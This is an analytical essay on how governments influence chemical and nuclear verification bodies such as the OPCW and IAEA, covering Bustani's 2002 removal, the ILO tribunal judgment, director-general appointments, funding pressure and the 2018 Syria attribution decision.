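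The cases differ in several ways. Ukraine, as a member state, could ask the OPCW for help and supplied samples, while the PKK can do neither through the OPCW. Ukraine has also reported more than 11,000 incidents. Turkey says that its forces have no chemical weapons, though this doesn't settle questions about tear gas, which any state may own for policing. These differences could justify less urgency, but they don't explain why no government would even put a question to Ankara. OPCW members did so to Moscow in October 2021 over Navalny's poisoning, according to FDD's *Statement to the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2022).

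Western governments answer the general charge of one-sidedness by saying that they condemn other users of chemical weapons too. Johnson noted that the JIM had blamed Islamic State for two attacks. EU Neighbours South's *Statement by the High Representative on the latest report* (2024) records that the EU condemned the group again when the OPCW held it responsible for a mustard-gas attack at Marea. These cases show that the investigators did not blame Assad for everything, but they are little evidence of how Western governments treat their partners, because Islamic State was not one of them.

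Their reply on Turkey itself is thin. The Morning Star, a British socialist newspaper hostile to the OPCW, reported that numerous Western governments had dismissed the allegations, but dismissing them doesn't explain away a minister's own statement to parliament. Turkey aligned itself with the EU's 2024 statement demanding accountability for chemical attacks "in Syria and beyond". It had also joined Russia and Iran at the 2023 Review Conference in defending the right of states to keep NGOs out, according to Albalawi and Burck, so a member of the Partnership supports one of the methods of obstruction.

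Governments also hold back for reasons other than favoritism. After Khan Sheikhoun, some Western governments, though opposed to Assad, seem to have put continued inspections in Syria ahead of accountability because they feared a major clash would weaken the inspection system, according to the Century Foundation, an American think tank. But fear of losing access can't explain the silence about Turkey, where there were no inspectors. Any of the Partnership's 39 other member states could ask Turkey to explain the minister's remark, and doing so would answer Moscow's charge of double standards better than another statement about Syria.

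## The view that politics is built into these bodies and has to be contained

Many scholars of international organizations assume that governments create these bodies to serve their own interests and keep pursuing those interests afterwards. They don't share the assumption, held by both Russia and its Western critics, that the OPCW would be neutral if the other side left it alone. Nor does it surprise them that NATO members question Moscow about tear gas but not Ankara. They ask how far the staff can act independently under pressure from governments, and what makes that possible.

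### Why governments would want an agent they cannot fully control

Political scientists usually approach this question with delegation theory, which they borrowed from economics. A principal, such as a company's shareholders, gives an agent, such as a manager, authority to act on terms the principal can revise or withdraw. The agent usually knows more about the work and may want different things, so principals choose agents carefully, limit their budgets and make them report. An agent with too much freedom may follow its own agenda, but a principal that controls its agent too closely might as well do the work itself. The theory fits verification bodies awkwardly because the principal is a group of governments that distrust one another and the agent's job is to inspect them.

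Governments delegate inspection partly to save money. Without the OPCW, each of the 193 parties would have to inspect the other 192 or take their word. But saving money doesn't explain why they would want the inspectors to be independent, since a cheap inspectorate could still take orders from governments.

Credibility is the better explanation. Robert Brown, a political scientist at Temple University, argued in his dissertation, *Nonproliferation through delegation*, that international organizations can be safer and more reliable intermediaries for information. His slides for a talk on the IAEA, *Controlling “the Absolute Weapon”* (2012), list political detachment as one of the things governments gain from an agent.

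Suppose the United States accuses Iran of hiding a centrifuge plant. Its satellite pictures may be excellent, but it also has reasons to accuse Iran whatever the pictures show, so Brazil can't tell how much to trust the accusation. A report from independent inspectors would be more informative. Say, using made-up numbers, that Brazil starts by thinking guilt and innocence equally likely, and that honest inspectors report a violation in 90 percent of guilty cases and 10 percent of innocent ones. After such a report, Brazil should put the chance of guilt at 90 percent. If there is an even chance that the inspectors write what Washington wants, the same report should raise Brazil's estimate only to about 63 percent. A report clearing Iran would be as convincing as before, because inspectors under Washington's orders would never write one.

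A government that wants to persuade others therefore benefits from inspectors who might embarrass it. But the benefit builds up over many cases, while the temptation to interfere arises when a particular finding threatens the government or an ally.

### Whether governments or staff cause the trouble

Some earlier research blamed staff. The economists Roland Vaubel and Axel Dreher argued that international officials use their freedom to enlarge their budgets and influence. The political scientists Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore described bureaucracies that come to treat their rules as ends in themselves. A verification inspectorate might similarly keep finding unresolved issues because they justify its jobs. If staff were the main problem, tighter control by governments would make organizations work better.

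Lall, in *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017), argues the reverse, that the main threat to an international organization's performance comes from its member states. Before they found an organization, governments look for common interests and agree to serve them. Later, circumstances change unexpectedly, and each government is tempted to use the organization for narrower ends. Similarly, a government may promise low inflation and then want to break the promise, and the standard remedy is an independent central bank. But domestic law protects a central bank's independence, while no authority above states enforces an international organization's rules against its members. Lall therefore expected an organization's performance to depend heavily on its independence in practice and little on its formal independence.

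### What the cross-organization studies found

Testing this requires a measure of independence. Haftel and Thompson (2006), in *The Independence of International Organizations*, pointed out that most arguments about how such organizations promote cooperation assume some independence from states, although nobody had properly defined or measured it. They proposed rules for coding independence and applied them to regional integration arrangements, such as trade blocs.

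Lall's study covered 53 organizations. He defined autonomy by whether the staff set the agenda, whether the governing body can decide without giving every state a veto, and whether the organization has money from sources other than states. He scored each organization twice, once from its formal rules and once from its practice, using its accounts and a survey of the organizations' heads. He measured performance with ratings by the British, Australian, Dutch, Swedish and Danish governments. Most of the ratings covered results, cost and management.

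Organizations with more autonomy in practice had better performance ratings in all six of Lall's main comparisons, and the relationship was statistically significant in five. Autonomy on paper had no significant relationship with performance in any of them. Autonomy in practice, together with an organization's age, staff size and presence in the field, accounted for 22 percent of the variation in average ratings, compared with 3 percent when autonomy on paper took its place. The two kinds of autonomy were only loosely related, with a correlation of 0.35.

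Two United Nations food agencies show how rules and practice can differ. The constitution of the Food and Agriculture Organization lets its director-general propose policy and provides for majority votes. In practice, committees of government delegates propose the main programs, and members decide almost everything by consensus. "The rules say one thing, but member states do something else," a senior official told Lall. At the World Food Programme, staff write the plans and the budget. During the Cold War, they pushed through aid projects in Cuba, Nicaragua and Vietnam despite informal opposition from the United States, historically the agency's largest donor. Lall chose these agencies because they are similar but have very different ratings, so the comparison illustrates his explanation but can't show how often it holds.

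In *Making International Institutions Work*, Lall (2023) repeated the analysis with 54 institutions and 293 observations and found the same pattern. The predicted rating is around the 18th percentile for institutions with the least practical autonomy and around the 92nd for those with the most. Governments might also reward successful organizations with more freedom, so the book tests whether performance affects autonomy. Lall concludes that causation runs both ways, but that the effect of autonomy on performance is stronger.

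### What these correlations can and cannot show

The book's 54 institutions do not include the IAEA, the OPCW or the CTBTO. Most of them work on development, health, the environment or humanitarian aid, and the ratings measure how well they deliver programs. A verification body performs well if its findings are correct, and no donor government's scorecard measures that.

The difference in stakes is a more serious problem. Governments may leave an organization alone because it does nothing that threatens them, and that may also make it easier for the organization to get results. Lall controls for an institution's field, the size of its membership and how much its members disagree, but none of these measures how much a particular decision matters to a great power. A report that an ally used sarin matters far more to a great power than most vaccine programs do, so verification bodies could face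 a kind of pressure that hardly appears in the data. The book does identify institutions that monitor compliance, and they had somewhat less practical autonomy than the others, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Lall's index also scores an organization higher if its members decide by majority rather than consensus, which reflects an assumption, not a finding. Majority voting frees an organization from control by any single government, but the majority can still influence the staff, which is what China and Russia complain about. The index's credit for non-government funding also suits verification bodies poorly, since few people would trust a chemical weapons inspectorate funded by private donations.

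Lall told the University of Oxford that institutions can be effective "only by preventing powerful member states from 'capturing'" them. The word "only" is stronger than the data allow, but the studies do count against the theory that staff are the main problem, which predicts that freer organizations do worse. They are also good evidence that formal rules are a poor guide to practice. This probably applies at least as much to verification, because governments with more at stake have more reason to get around a rule. The clauses in all three founding texts that forbid governments to influence the staff are therefore weak evidence that the staff are free of influence.

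### The growth of the IAEA's authority

*Measuring Delegation* (Brown 2009), published in the *Review of International Organizations*, scores how much authority states have handed over to an organization. The score adds up ten indicators, including the organization's power to monitor, judge compliance and enforce, its freedom to hire and raise money, and the size of its staff and budget. The IAEA scored about 16 in 1958, its first full year, and about 20 in 1970, when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force. From 1998 to 2007 it averaged nearly 28.

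Much of the increase after 1990 followed the discovery in 1991 that Iraq had run a covert nuclear program that the IAEA had missed. Governments responded by giving the agency more power to look for undeclared activity and letting it use intelligence and other information from outside its own inspections. They also gave up their veto over the hiring of their own nationals. But governments have also taken control back. Brown reports that they enlarged the Board in 1972 explicitly to make the secretariat less independent of the states that would bear most of the new inspections.

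Brown's summary of the 2012 talk describes the agency's path from "super-power pawn" to multinational forum to international nuclear authority. By authority he means the power to issue rules and commands that others expect they must obey. In his book *Nuclear Authority*, he asks how an agency that states created to help them cooperate came to have power over them. According to James Landreth, a US Navy officer who reviewed the book for Air University Press, Brown's answer is that demand for the agency's autonomy persisted and states remained willing to cede authority to it.

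The score's weakness for studying politicization is that it treats each organization largely as one actor. Brown counts the IAEA's Board, on which governments sit, as an agent of the full membership and credits the agency with the Board's power to judge compliance. The OPCW gets full marks for enforcement, largely for powers that belong to its Conference of governments, such as suspending a member's rights. A rising score shows that states have delegated more authority to the organization, but not that its secretariat has become more independent of the states that run it. States also have more to gain from capturing a stronger organization.

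### The realist objection

John Mearsheimer of the University of Chicago holds that institutions have little independence to measure. In *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994), he argued that states worry above all about their security and their power relative to others. The strongest states therefore create institutions and shape them to keep or increase their share of power. On this account, which political scientists call realism, an institution reflects the distribution of power and has almost no effect of its own on what states do. If institutions and cooperation tend to occur together, that is because powerful states wanted both. Lall notes the odd consequence that realists can count an institution as effective as long as it advances the interests of the powerful.

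Much of the record fits this view. The United States got the OPCW's director-general removed in 2002, and the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto binding consequences for themselves. Realists could explain even the growth in the IAEA's authority, because the largest gains came in the 1990s, when the United States had no rival and wanted stricter inspections. Brown tested realist explanations against institutionalist ones, in which states delegate authority to solve shared problems, and concluded that the reasons for delegation are complex.

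The IAEA's conduct before the Iraq war is harder to fit into the realist account. On 7 March 2003 its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons program. This finding was correct, and it contradicted the United States, the most powerful state in the world. It did not stop the invasion, which began less than two weeks later. The case is much easier to reconcile with Mearsheimer's claim that institutions don't change what great powers do than with the claim that they only reflect what those powers want.

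Realism also has trouble explaining why governments work so hard to influence bodies that supposedly don't matter. If the OPCW had no effect, Russia would have had little reason to send agents to hack its network, and the United States would have had little reason to campaign against its director-general. A realist could answer that these bodies are useful for propaganda, but that is true only if some governments believe their findings, in which case the bodies do affect what governments believe.

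A more modest realism, in which staff have freedom only where great powers tolerate it, is much more plausible and is close to delegation theory. The remaining disagreement is about how much a great power loses by interfering, and whether that loss is ever large enough to stop it when it cares about the outcome.

### Where the three views part

Someone who thinks powerful states use these bodies against rivals, someone who thinks violators hide behind complaints of politicization, and someone who thinks politics is unavoidable can agree on most of what happened. They disagree about six questions:

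- Who controls the leadership? If a powerful member can remove a director-general or starve the budget, the written guarantees of independence are worth little. The scholars would expect this unless interference has a price.
- Who may attribute an attack? Delegation theory suggests that staff would be believed more readily than governments, but also that naming culprits gives governments more reason to lean on the staff.
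- Were the findings right? This matters most for the charge that inspectors fabricate evidence.
- What drives the votes? Evidence and alliances often point the same way, and the informative cases are those in which they don't.
- Who supplies the evidence? A secretariat that depends on national laboratories and intelligence may be less independent than its rules suggest, even if nobody gives it orders.
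- Does legal status matter? Lall's results suggest that practice counts for more than formal rules. The CTBTO, which runs a working monitoring network under a treaty that is not in force, is an unusually direct test of that.

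## Control over the director-general and the budget

In April 2002 the members of the OPCW dismissed its first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, three years before his term was due to end. The United States had demanded it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no procedure for dismissing a director-general.

### The removal of José Bustani

The Conference appointed Bustani in May 1997. In May 2000, a year before his first term ran out, it reappointed him by acclamation until May 2005. The OPCW later said that some members already disliked his management and had accepted him only because nobody else was standing. Bustani replied that a year was ample time to find another candidate, since members later replaced him in two months. Both arguments appear in the International Labour Organization Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232*, the 2003 ruling on his dismissal.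 The tribunal, part of a UN agency, hears employment disputes from many international organizations.

On 28 February 2002 the American representative to the OPCW asked Bustani to resign. A week later the State Department gave all members a paper listing 30 complaints about him, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General* (2002). By Bustani's account, the United States had also asked the Brazilian government to have him resign and be "reassigned". He refused to leave.

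In March the United States put a no-confidence motion to the Executive Council. Seventeen members supported it, five opposed it and 18 abstained. It needed 28 votes, so it failed. The State Department nevertheless argued that the vote proved Bustani could no longer lead, and even Disarmament Diplomacy described the motion as carried.

The United States then asked for a special session of the full Conference, and a third of the members agreed to hold one. On 22 April the Conference ended Bustani's appointment with immediate effect, by 48 votes to seven with 43 abstentions. Disarmament Diplomacy listed only six opponents (Brazil, China, Cuba, Iran, Mexico and Russia), but the judgment and Stanič (2004), *Bustani v. Organisation For the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Judgment No. 2232*, both give seven.

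Both organs require a two-thirds majority, but abstentions count against a motion only in the Council. If each organ had used the other's rule, both results would have been reversed. In March, 17 of the 22 Council members who took a side voted against Bustani, well over two-thirds. In April, his opponents made up only a third of the convention's 145 parties. Two weeks before the special session, Bustani's assistant still believed that the United States would need two-thirds of the whole membership.

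Some states paid their overdue contributions days or hours before the vote, which allowed them to take part. Brazilian newspapers alleged that the United States had offered to pay other members' debts in return for support. An unnamed State Department official said there was "absolutely nothing" to the allegation.

### Why the United States wanted Bustani out

American officials said the problem was bad management. They accused Bustani of mishandling money, demoralizing his staff and pursuing "ill-considered initiatives". Donald Mahley, who led the US delegation, told the special session that management had been a main topic at almost every Council meeting and that Bustani had failed to keep spending in line with income.

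Trevor Findlay, who then ran VERTIC, a London research centre on verification, offered some independent support for this. He called the American campaign "ham fisted" and said the United States had helped cause the OPCW's problems by not paying its dues. But he also wrote that the organization's management and transparency "leave a lot to be desired".

The American case offered few specifics. Mahley said he did not intend to discuss specific instances, and some delegations reportedly booed him. Douglas Scott, president of the Markland Group, a Canadian disarmament organization, reviewed the 30 complaints for delegates and found none that alleged corruption, disobedience to the members or actions beyond Bustani's legal powers. He wrote that about a quarter of them resulted from an inadequate budget, for which the United States was largely to blame.

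Bustani attributed the campaign against him to his efforts to persuade Iraq to join the convention, which would have opened the country to OPCW inspectors. His defenders argued that Iraqi membership might have removed a reason for war, less than a year before the American invasion. When a reporter asked whether the campaign had anything to do with Iraq, State Department spokesman Richard Boucher talked about good management and did not answer. Another American official called the idea "silly" and a sign of Bustani's inflated ego.

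Bustani also suggested motives other than Iraq. He told a Brazilian newspaper that Americans were not used to having their companies inspected, and he told the Conference that a member state he did not name had tried to make him hand over every inspection report. If the real grievance was his refusal to give powerful countries special treatment, the United States might have wanted to remove him even without the prospect of war.

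These explanations are compatible. The United States could have disliked both how Bustani ran his office and what he did with it, and Bustani said that his approach to Iraq was one of the things the Americans held against him. The evidence that Iraq was decisive is circumstantial, and the timing fits but proves little. The other members' motives are a bit easier to see. The United States paid more than a fifth of the OPCW's budget, and Bustani told the tribunal that it had threatened to stop paying if he stayed. Scott assumed that some governments were voting with Washington because they feared the organization would otherwise collapse. Such governments could have voted against Bustani even if they thought he was a good director-general.

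### What the tribunal decided

Bustani filed his complaint in July 2002, and the tribunal delivered its judgment a year later. The tribunal first had to decide whether it could hear the case, and the OPCW gave three reasons to refuse.

The OPCW first argued that Bustani had never been a "staff member", because its rules define staff as people under the director-general's authority. The tribunal rejected this and treated him as an international civil servant like the rest, because the convention's ban on taking instructions from governments covers the director-general together with inspectors and other staff.

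The second objection was that the Conference's decision was political, while staff may appeal only against administrative ones. In an earlier case, the tribunal had declined to review a resolution by the highest conference of the International Telecommunication Union. In this case, it held that ending one person's appointment early is an administrative decision, even if the organization's supreme body makes it for political reasons.

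The OPCW pointed out that staff must go through an internal appeals council before they reach the tribunal. Bustani would have had to appeal the Conference's decision to a council set up under his own authority, then wait for his successor to rule on the appeal. Both sides agreed that this made no sense, and the tribunal concluded that he could appeal to it directly.

On the merits, the ILO Administrative Tribunal accepted that members had convened the special session properly and that the Conference has broad powers over the secretariat. But the only reason they gave for dismissing Bustani was a "lack of confidence", which the judges found "extremely vague". The judges' main argument was that a fixed term secures the independence of an organization's head by protecting him from pressure, and it can't do so if the members who appointed him may end it whenever they like. They left open that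 members might dismiss a head for grave misconduct if he could first defend himself before an independent and impartial body, but Bustani had been given no such hearing.

The tribunal set the dismissal aside and ordered the OPCW to pay Bustani's salary up to May 2005, less anything it had paid him when he left. It also awarded him 5,000 euros in costs and 50,000 euros for moral injury. He had asked for a million, which he planned to give back to the OPCW for technical assistance to developing countries.

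The judges did not determine why the United States wanted Bustani removed. They wrote that the Conference "felt bound" to dismiss him at American insistence, but because they found the dismissal unlawful on other grounds, they did not address his claim that the Conference had misused its authority under financial pressure. The judgment makes no finding about Iraq, though some people cite it as if it did.

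The ruling did not restore Bustani to office. He had not asked for reinstatement, which would probably have caused problems because a new director-general had been at work for almost a year. The members that wanted him out therefore got what they wanted. The OPCW paid the compensation, so every member contributed, including Brazil and the others that had voted to keep him. A few years of one official's salary is almost no deterrent to a large government.

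### Whether a staff tribunal may judge the members

The international lawyer Jan Klabbers described the ruling as possible "constitutionalism in disguise". On this reading, the tribunal took a shortcut by removing the politics from a highly political decision to bring it under the rule of law, and did not admit doing so. *Casenote*, a legal commentary on the case, raises the related difficulty that the judgment mostly treats the director-general as an employee, although he is also part of the organization's constitutional structure and has his own responsibilities under the treaty.

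The objection that members should be able to remove a director-general they have lost confidence in has some force. Parliaments remove prime ministers for lack of confidence without proving misconduct, and no labour court reviews the decision. If most members honestly believe that a director-general is ruining the organization, it seems odd to make them prove grave misconduct to an independent panel, particularly since the convention does not provide for one.

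But a prime minister is supposed to carry out the wishes of the majority, whereas the head of an inspectorate must sometimes report things the majority would rather not hear, which makes the job more like a judge's. It is also hard to see where else Bustani could have taken his case. The OPCW suggested negotiation, mediation or arbitration, but these require the consent of the organization that had just dismissed him. The ruling also limits member states less than its critics imply. They can still decline to renew a director-general's term, or remove one early if they are willing to pay compensation.

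Member states could therefore still easily dismiss a director-general simply because they disliked him, although doing so was now unlawful. UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, had already written the tribunal's jurisdiction into its director-general's contract in 1999. Such a clause avoids the argument over who may hear the case, but it would not have kept Bustani in his job either.

### ElBaradei's third term

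Three years after removing Bustani, the United States tried and failed to end Mohamed ElBaradei's time at the IAEA. He had contradicted American claims about Iraq before the war, and the Bush administration also thought he was too soft on Iran. Washington officially objected that nobody should head a UN agency for more than two terms. Large donors favoured this limit, but it is not in the IAEA's Statute. American newspapers reported in December 2004 that US intelligence had been listening to his calls with Iranian diplomats.

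The United States tried to prevent Mohamed ElBaradei's reappointment as director-general of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but no rival candidate came forward and hardly any government publicly joined the campaign. Blocking him should have been easier than dismissing a sitting director-general, because a candidate needs two-thirds of the Board, so a little over a third could have stopped him. In June 2005 the United States dropped its opposition and the Board reappointed him by consensus. He and the agency won the Nobel Peace Prize that October.

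Circumstances were different from those of 2002. ElBaradei had been right about Iraq, which made it awkward to call him unreliable. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran and needed an inspectorate that Tehran would still deal with. The IAEA was also not in a financial crisis like the one that had made the OPCW's members nervous about American money. With only two cases to compare, it is hard to say which of these differences mattered most, but in both cases the United States could start a campaign by itself and needed other members' support to succeed.

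### Grossi's candidacy for the United Nations

Governments can also offer a director-general something he wants. Rafael Grossi, who has led the IAEA since 2019, is running for UN secretary-general for the term that starts on 1 January 2027. His own country, Argentina, nominated him, and its foreign ministry praised him as impartial and effective in international crises, according to World Nuclear News' *Argentina nominates Grossi for UN Secretary General role*. His candidacy gives him a personal stake in the work for which the ministry recommended him.

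To win the Security Council's recommendation for UN secretary-general, a candidate needs at least nine of its 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. Of the five permanent members, the United States, Britain and France want a hard line on Iran, while Russia and China oppose one. Each therefore had the power to block Grossi's candidacy while his inspectors were reporting on Iran and the IAEA Board was deciding whether to refer the country to the Council.

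UN member states had said that candidates "holding positions in the UN system should consider suspending their work" to avoid conflicts of interest, but this wording did not require them to do so. Grossi stayed on as IAEA director-general while running for UN secretary-general, as PassBlue's *Grossi Holds On to His IAEA Job While Running for UN Boss* (2026) reported. There was a case for staying, since the IAEA would otherwise have lost its director-general during a war over the sites it inspects.

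Iran was early to oppose Grossi's candidacy for UN secretary-general. *Iran Opposes Grossi's UN Secretary-General Candidacy* (Vilches Arguello, 2025) reports that in December 2025 Iran's ambassador told the Security Council that Grossi had failed to uphold international law because he did not condemn the American and Israeli strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. Condemning the strikes would have pleased Iran and probably led the United States to veto his candidacy. But silence is also normal for the head of a technical agency, so it is poor evidence of ambition.

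The Security Council tests candidates in secret straw polls, whose results usually leak. On 30 October 2026 Grossi came second with nine votes of encouragement, four of discouragement and two of no opinion, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 7th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 9th straw poll for next secretary-general* (2026) reported that he was still second on 20 November. In the tenth poll, on 30 November, his support fell to seven votes, with eight against, including three from permanent members, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). By 4 December the Council had not agreed on anyone, and diplomats had turned their attention to two other candidates.

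Nobody knows which three permanent members discouraged him, but at least one must have been the United States, Britain or France, since the only other permanent members are Russia and China. That would be surprising if he had been earning the job by serving the West over Iran. But governments choose a secretary-general for many reasons, and the vote may have had nothing to do with his work at the IAEA.

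No public evidence shows that Grossi's candidacy changed a finding, but such evidence would be very hard to find. Bustani's case left letters, votes and a judgment, whereas a director-general who softens a sentence with his next job in mind may leave no trace, and may not quite admit it to himself. Even if he behaves perfectly, an open candidacy gives every government that dislikes a report a reason to say that he wrote it for votes. Since Grossi needed both camps to accept him, the likelier temptation was to avoid offending anyone, which can make an inspectorate's reports bland without making them false.

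### How the OPCW chose Dallafior

The OPCW's latest appointment of a director-general ended more smoothly. Eleven candidates competed, and the Executive Council needed ten informal straw polls before it agreed in October 2025 on Sabrina Dallafior Matter, a Swiss diplomat. Germany's ambassador chaired the Council, and the German Permanent Representation's *110th Executive Council under German chairmanship* (2025) described the process as transparent and inclusive but challenging. The Conference then appointed her to a term ending in July 2030, according to the OPCW's *Appointment of the Next Director-General* (2025).

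A director-general whom every Council member accepted is harder to portray as one side's choice. However, Russia had no seat on the Council at the time, so the agreement did not include the member most hostile to the secretariat's work. Consensus may also favour candidates who have never displeased an important government, because any Council member can hold out against someone it finds too independent. Nothing suggests that this happened with Dallafior, whose term began only in July 2026.

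The director-general's protection against dismissal is not obviously better than Bustani's was. The convention is unchanged, and her contract follows terms that the Conference adopted in July 2002, at the same special session where it had removed him. She can serve one more term if members agree, so governments she displeases before 2030 can decline to renew her, and the 2003 judgment would not help her if they did.

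### Money

All three bodies get most of their money from assessed contributions, which are compulsory and based on the UN scale, so each country's share roughly reflects the size of its economy. The United States pays the largest share, more than a fifth. China's share of the UN scale has grown to about 20 percent, and Russia's is about 2 percent. A US threat to stop paying is therefore serious, and a Chinese threat would now be almost as serious, but a Russian one matters much less. Russia has mostly fought over the OPCW's budget by voting against it.

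The penalty for not paying is mild, since members of the OPCW and the IAEA keep their vote until they owe two years' dues. A country with a 22 percent share could owe nearly 44 percent of one year's budget and still vote on how the money is spent.

States sometimes pay late for reasons unrelated to an organization's findings. Since the 1980s the United States has paid many of its international dues months late because it takes the money from a budget year that begins in October, which leaves organizations short of cash for much of the year. Late payment becomes leverage when a government attaches a demand to it, as the United States did in 2002, if Bustani's account is right. The routine delay may have added to the pressure in that case, since an organization already short of money takes a threat more seriously. A government can then cite the shortage as evidence of bad management, which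 is roughly what Scott thought had happened with a quarter of the American complaints.

Governments can also pay for some activities and not others. From 2001 the Bush administration refused to fund the test-ban organization's preparations for on-site inspections but kept paying for the monitoring stations, whose data it wanted. Selective funding is more precise than a general cut, and it lets a member shape what the secretariat can do without winning a vote on its mandate.

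Members can also influence a verification body's work through voluntary contributions, which they give on top of their dues and usually earmark for a purpose. These contributions paid for much of the IAEA's monitoring of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, for example. They can fund work that a hostile minority wants to block. But they also lead inspectors to do more of what rich members care about, which lends some support to the complaint about selective scrutiny even when every inspection is honest.

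In October 2025 the OPCW's Executive Council agreed on the budget for 2026 and 2027 by consensus, for the first time since 2018, the German Permanent Representation to the OPCW reported. This is encouraging, though Russia's absence from the Council may explain a good part of it, and agreeing on a budget does not guarantee that members will pay. The Trump administration's funding cuts have hit the United Nations hard, ABC News reported in December 2026, and the test-ban organization was already short of money that summer. A government can weaken an inspectorate by withholding money without needing 48 votes or a list of complaints, and an inspector whose trip is cancelled for lack of funds has no dismissal to challenge before a tribunal.

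## Whether the OPCW may name those who used chemical weapons in Syria

Governments can also limit a secretariat by deciding which questions it may answer. In June 2018, OPCW members let the secretariat name the users of chemical weapons in Syria. Russia still says they had no right to do so.

### How the Security Council's investigation ended

The OPCW created its Fact-Finding Mission (FFM) in 2014 to determine whether chemical weapons had been used. According to Clingendael Spectator's *The OPCW and Chemical Weapons* (2020), the mission depended on an agreement between the Director-General and the Syrian government. The FFM could not assign blame, and Syria would have had little reason to admit a team that might accuse it.

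In August 2015 the UN Security Council, with Russia voting in favour, passed Resolution 2235, which created the Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) to identify, "to the greatest extent feasible", the people, groups or governments behind the attacks. The resolution obliged Syria to give the JIM access to the places, people and materials it judged relevant. *OPCW Blames Syria for 2017 Attacks* (Masterson, 2020) recounts that the JIM blamed the Syrian government for four of the six incidents it investigated. It blamed Islamic State for the other two.

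Russia vetoed a renewal of the mandate of the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) on 24 October 2017, two days before the JIM blamed Syria for the sarin attack on Khan Sheikhoun. It vetoed two more renewals in November, and the mandate lapsed. The first veto can't have been a reaction to the published Khan Sheikhoun report, but the JIM had already blamed Syrian forces for three earlier attacks.

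### The vote of June 2018

No government has a veto at the OPCW, so in May 2018 Britain, the United States and nine other members asked for a special session of the Conference. It had held only three special sessions in 21 years, according to Al-Bab's *Political wrangling*. Russia and China prepared a rival draft. Under it, the Director-General would have kept "operational control" of missions such as the FFM, but member states would have set each mission's mandate and chosen its members. Russia presented this as more efficient. If the Executive Council had made those choices, 14 of its 41 members could have held up any investigation they disliked.

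Russia and China withdrew their draft in favour of one from Burundi. The Conference then voted down five amendments to the British draft, none of which won more than 23 votes. On 27 June it adopted the British draft by 82 votes to 24, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session of the Conference* (2018). Burundi withdrew its text.

Of the 111 members that Russia counts as not supporting the decision, 41 did not attend. Another 26 abstained, according to McLeish's chapter *Chemical weapons* in a yearbook from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. The rest were 24 that voted no and 20 that attended but did not vote.

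The 24 states that voted against the decision included Syria's protectors but also India, South Africa, the Philippines, Uganda and Botswana. Botswana had just helped defeat amendments from Belarus, Venezuela and Iran. India objected that the decision gave the Director-General, "as an individual, unprecedented and unchecked powers", which governments could exploit for partisan ends. The 82 states that voted in favour included Ghana, Kuwait, Mexico, Nigeria, Qatar and Singapore as well as Western states. Argentina, Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya attended but voted neither way.

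The OPCW's 2018 decision, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use*, has two main parts. Paragraph 10 requires the secretariat to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria, and the secretariat created the Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) to do this. Paragraph 20 allows any member state investigating a possible chemical attack on its own territory to ask the Director-General for experts to help identify those responsible.

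In October 2025 Russia's ambassador, Tarabrin, told the Executive Council that the 2018 decision concerned only Syria, according to TASS's *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons* (2025). That is true of the Investigation and Identification Team (IIT), but paragraph 20 of the decision lets any member state investigating possible chemical weapons use on its territory ask the OPCW for help identifying those responsible. Ukraine could ask for such help, and so could Iraq, where Turkish forces used tear gas, according to Turkey's own minister.

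### Attempts to delay and defund the team

Members that had opposed the decision then opposed funding it. In October 2018 the Executive Council voted on a 2019 budget that included money for the new work. Twenty-seven members voted in favour, five voted against and eight abstained, leaving the budget one vote short of the 28 it needed. A Russian alternative got six votes.

The budget went to the full Conference in November, where abstentions do not count. Russia and Iran proposed three amendments and lost each vote, and the budget passed by 99 to 27, with 18 abstentions. A separate fund for the computer systems the team needed passed by 94 to 26, with 23 abstentions.

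Russia and China also proposed a working group to review how the organization was carrying out the June decision. Al-Bab describes the group's task as deciding whether attribution was compatible with the convention, and suggests the proposal was a delaying tactic. The Conference rejected it by 82 votes to 30, with 31 abstentions. The suspicion is reasonable, since the group could have talked for years while the IIT waited. But whether the convention allowed attribution was a real legal question, and members had answered it by voting.

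### Whether the decision was lawful

The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that correct voting procedure does not make a resolution lawful if it exceeds an organization's powers. The 82 votes therefore show only that the Conference followed its rules, not that its decision was lawful.

Georgy Kalamanov, who led Russia's delegation, argued that the convention gives no part of the OPCW the power to attribute attacks, that attribution belongs to the Security Council, and that any new power requires an amendment. *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties* (Orakhelashvili, 2020) makes the fullest academic case against the decision. Orakhelashvili, an international lawyer at the University of Birmingham, agrees with Russia's conclusion but not all of its reasoning.

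The claim about the Security Council is the weakest, because a report that names a culprit doesn't force anyone to do anything. Kalamanov argued that only the Council may coerce states and that attribution is an important part of coercion. Even Orakhelashvili, however, accepts that establishing responsibility is not enforcement, and that the Council has no monopoly on it. The Council's creation of the JIM doesn't show that only the Council could set up such an investigation.

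His better argument is that the IIT has less practical power than the JIM. The JIM worked under a resolution that required Syria to give it access, and no OPCW organ can issue one. Syria refused the IIT's head a visa. The Director-General, Fernando Arias, replied that Syria had a duty to cooperate as a party to the convention, but this had no effect. This is a good reason to expect less from the IIT than from the JIM, but difficulty getting access does not make the IIT unlawful.

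Russia's broadest claim, that no part of the OPCW may attribute an attack, is hard to reconcile with the convention's text. The convention bans the use of chemical weapons, and Article VIII requires the Conference to "review compliance" (paragraph 20) and the Executive Council to consider cases of non-compliance (paragraphs 35 and 36). Neither organ can decide whether Syria complied with the ban on use without deciding whether Syria carried out an attack.

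Orakhelashvili concedes part of this. He describes the organization's general powers as broad and thinks the Conference could arguably set up an attribution mechanism of its own. His main objection is that the Conference gave the job to the secretariat. He has three textual arguments:

- Verification tests whether a state has told the truth about the weapons it possesses, whereas attribution concerns what it did in a war.
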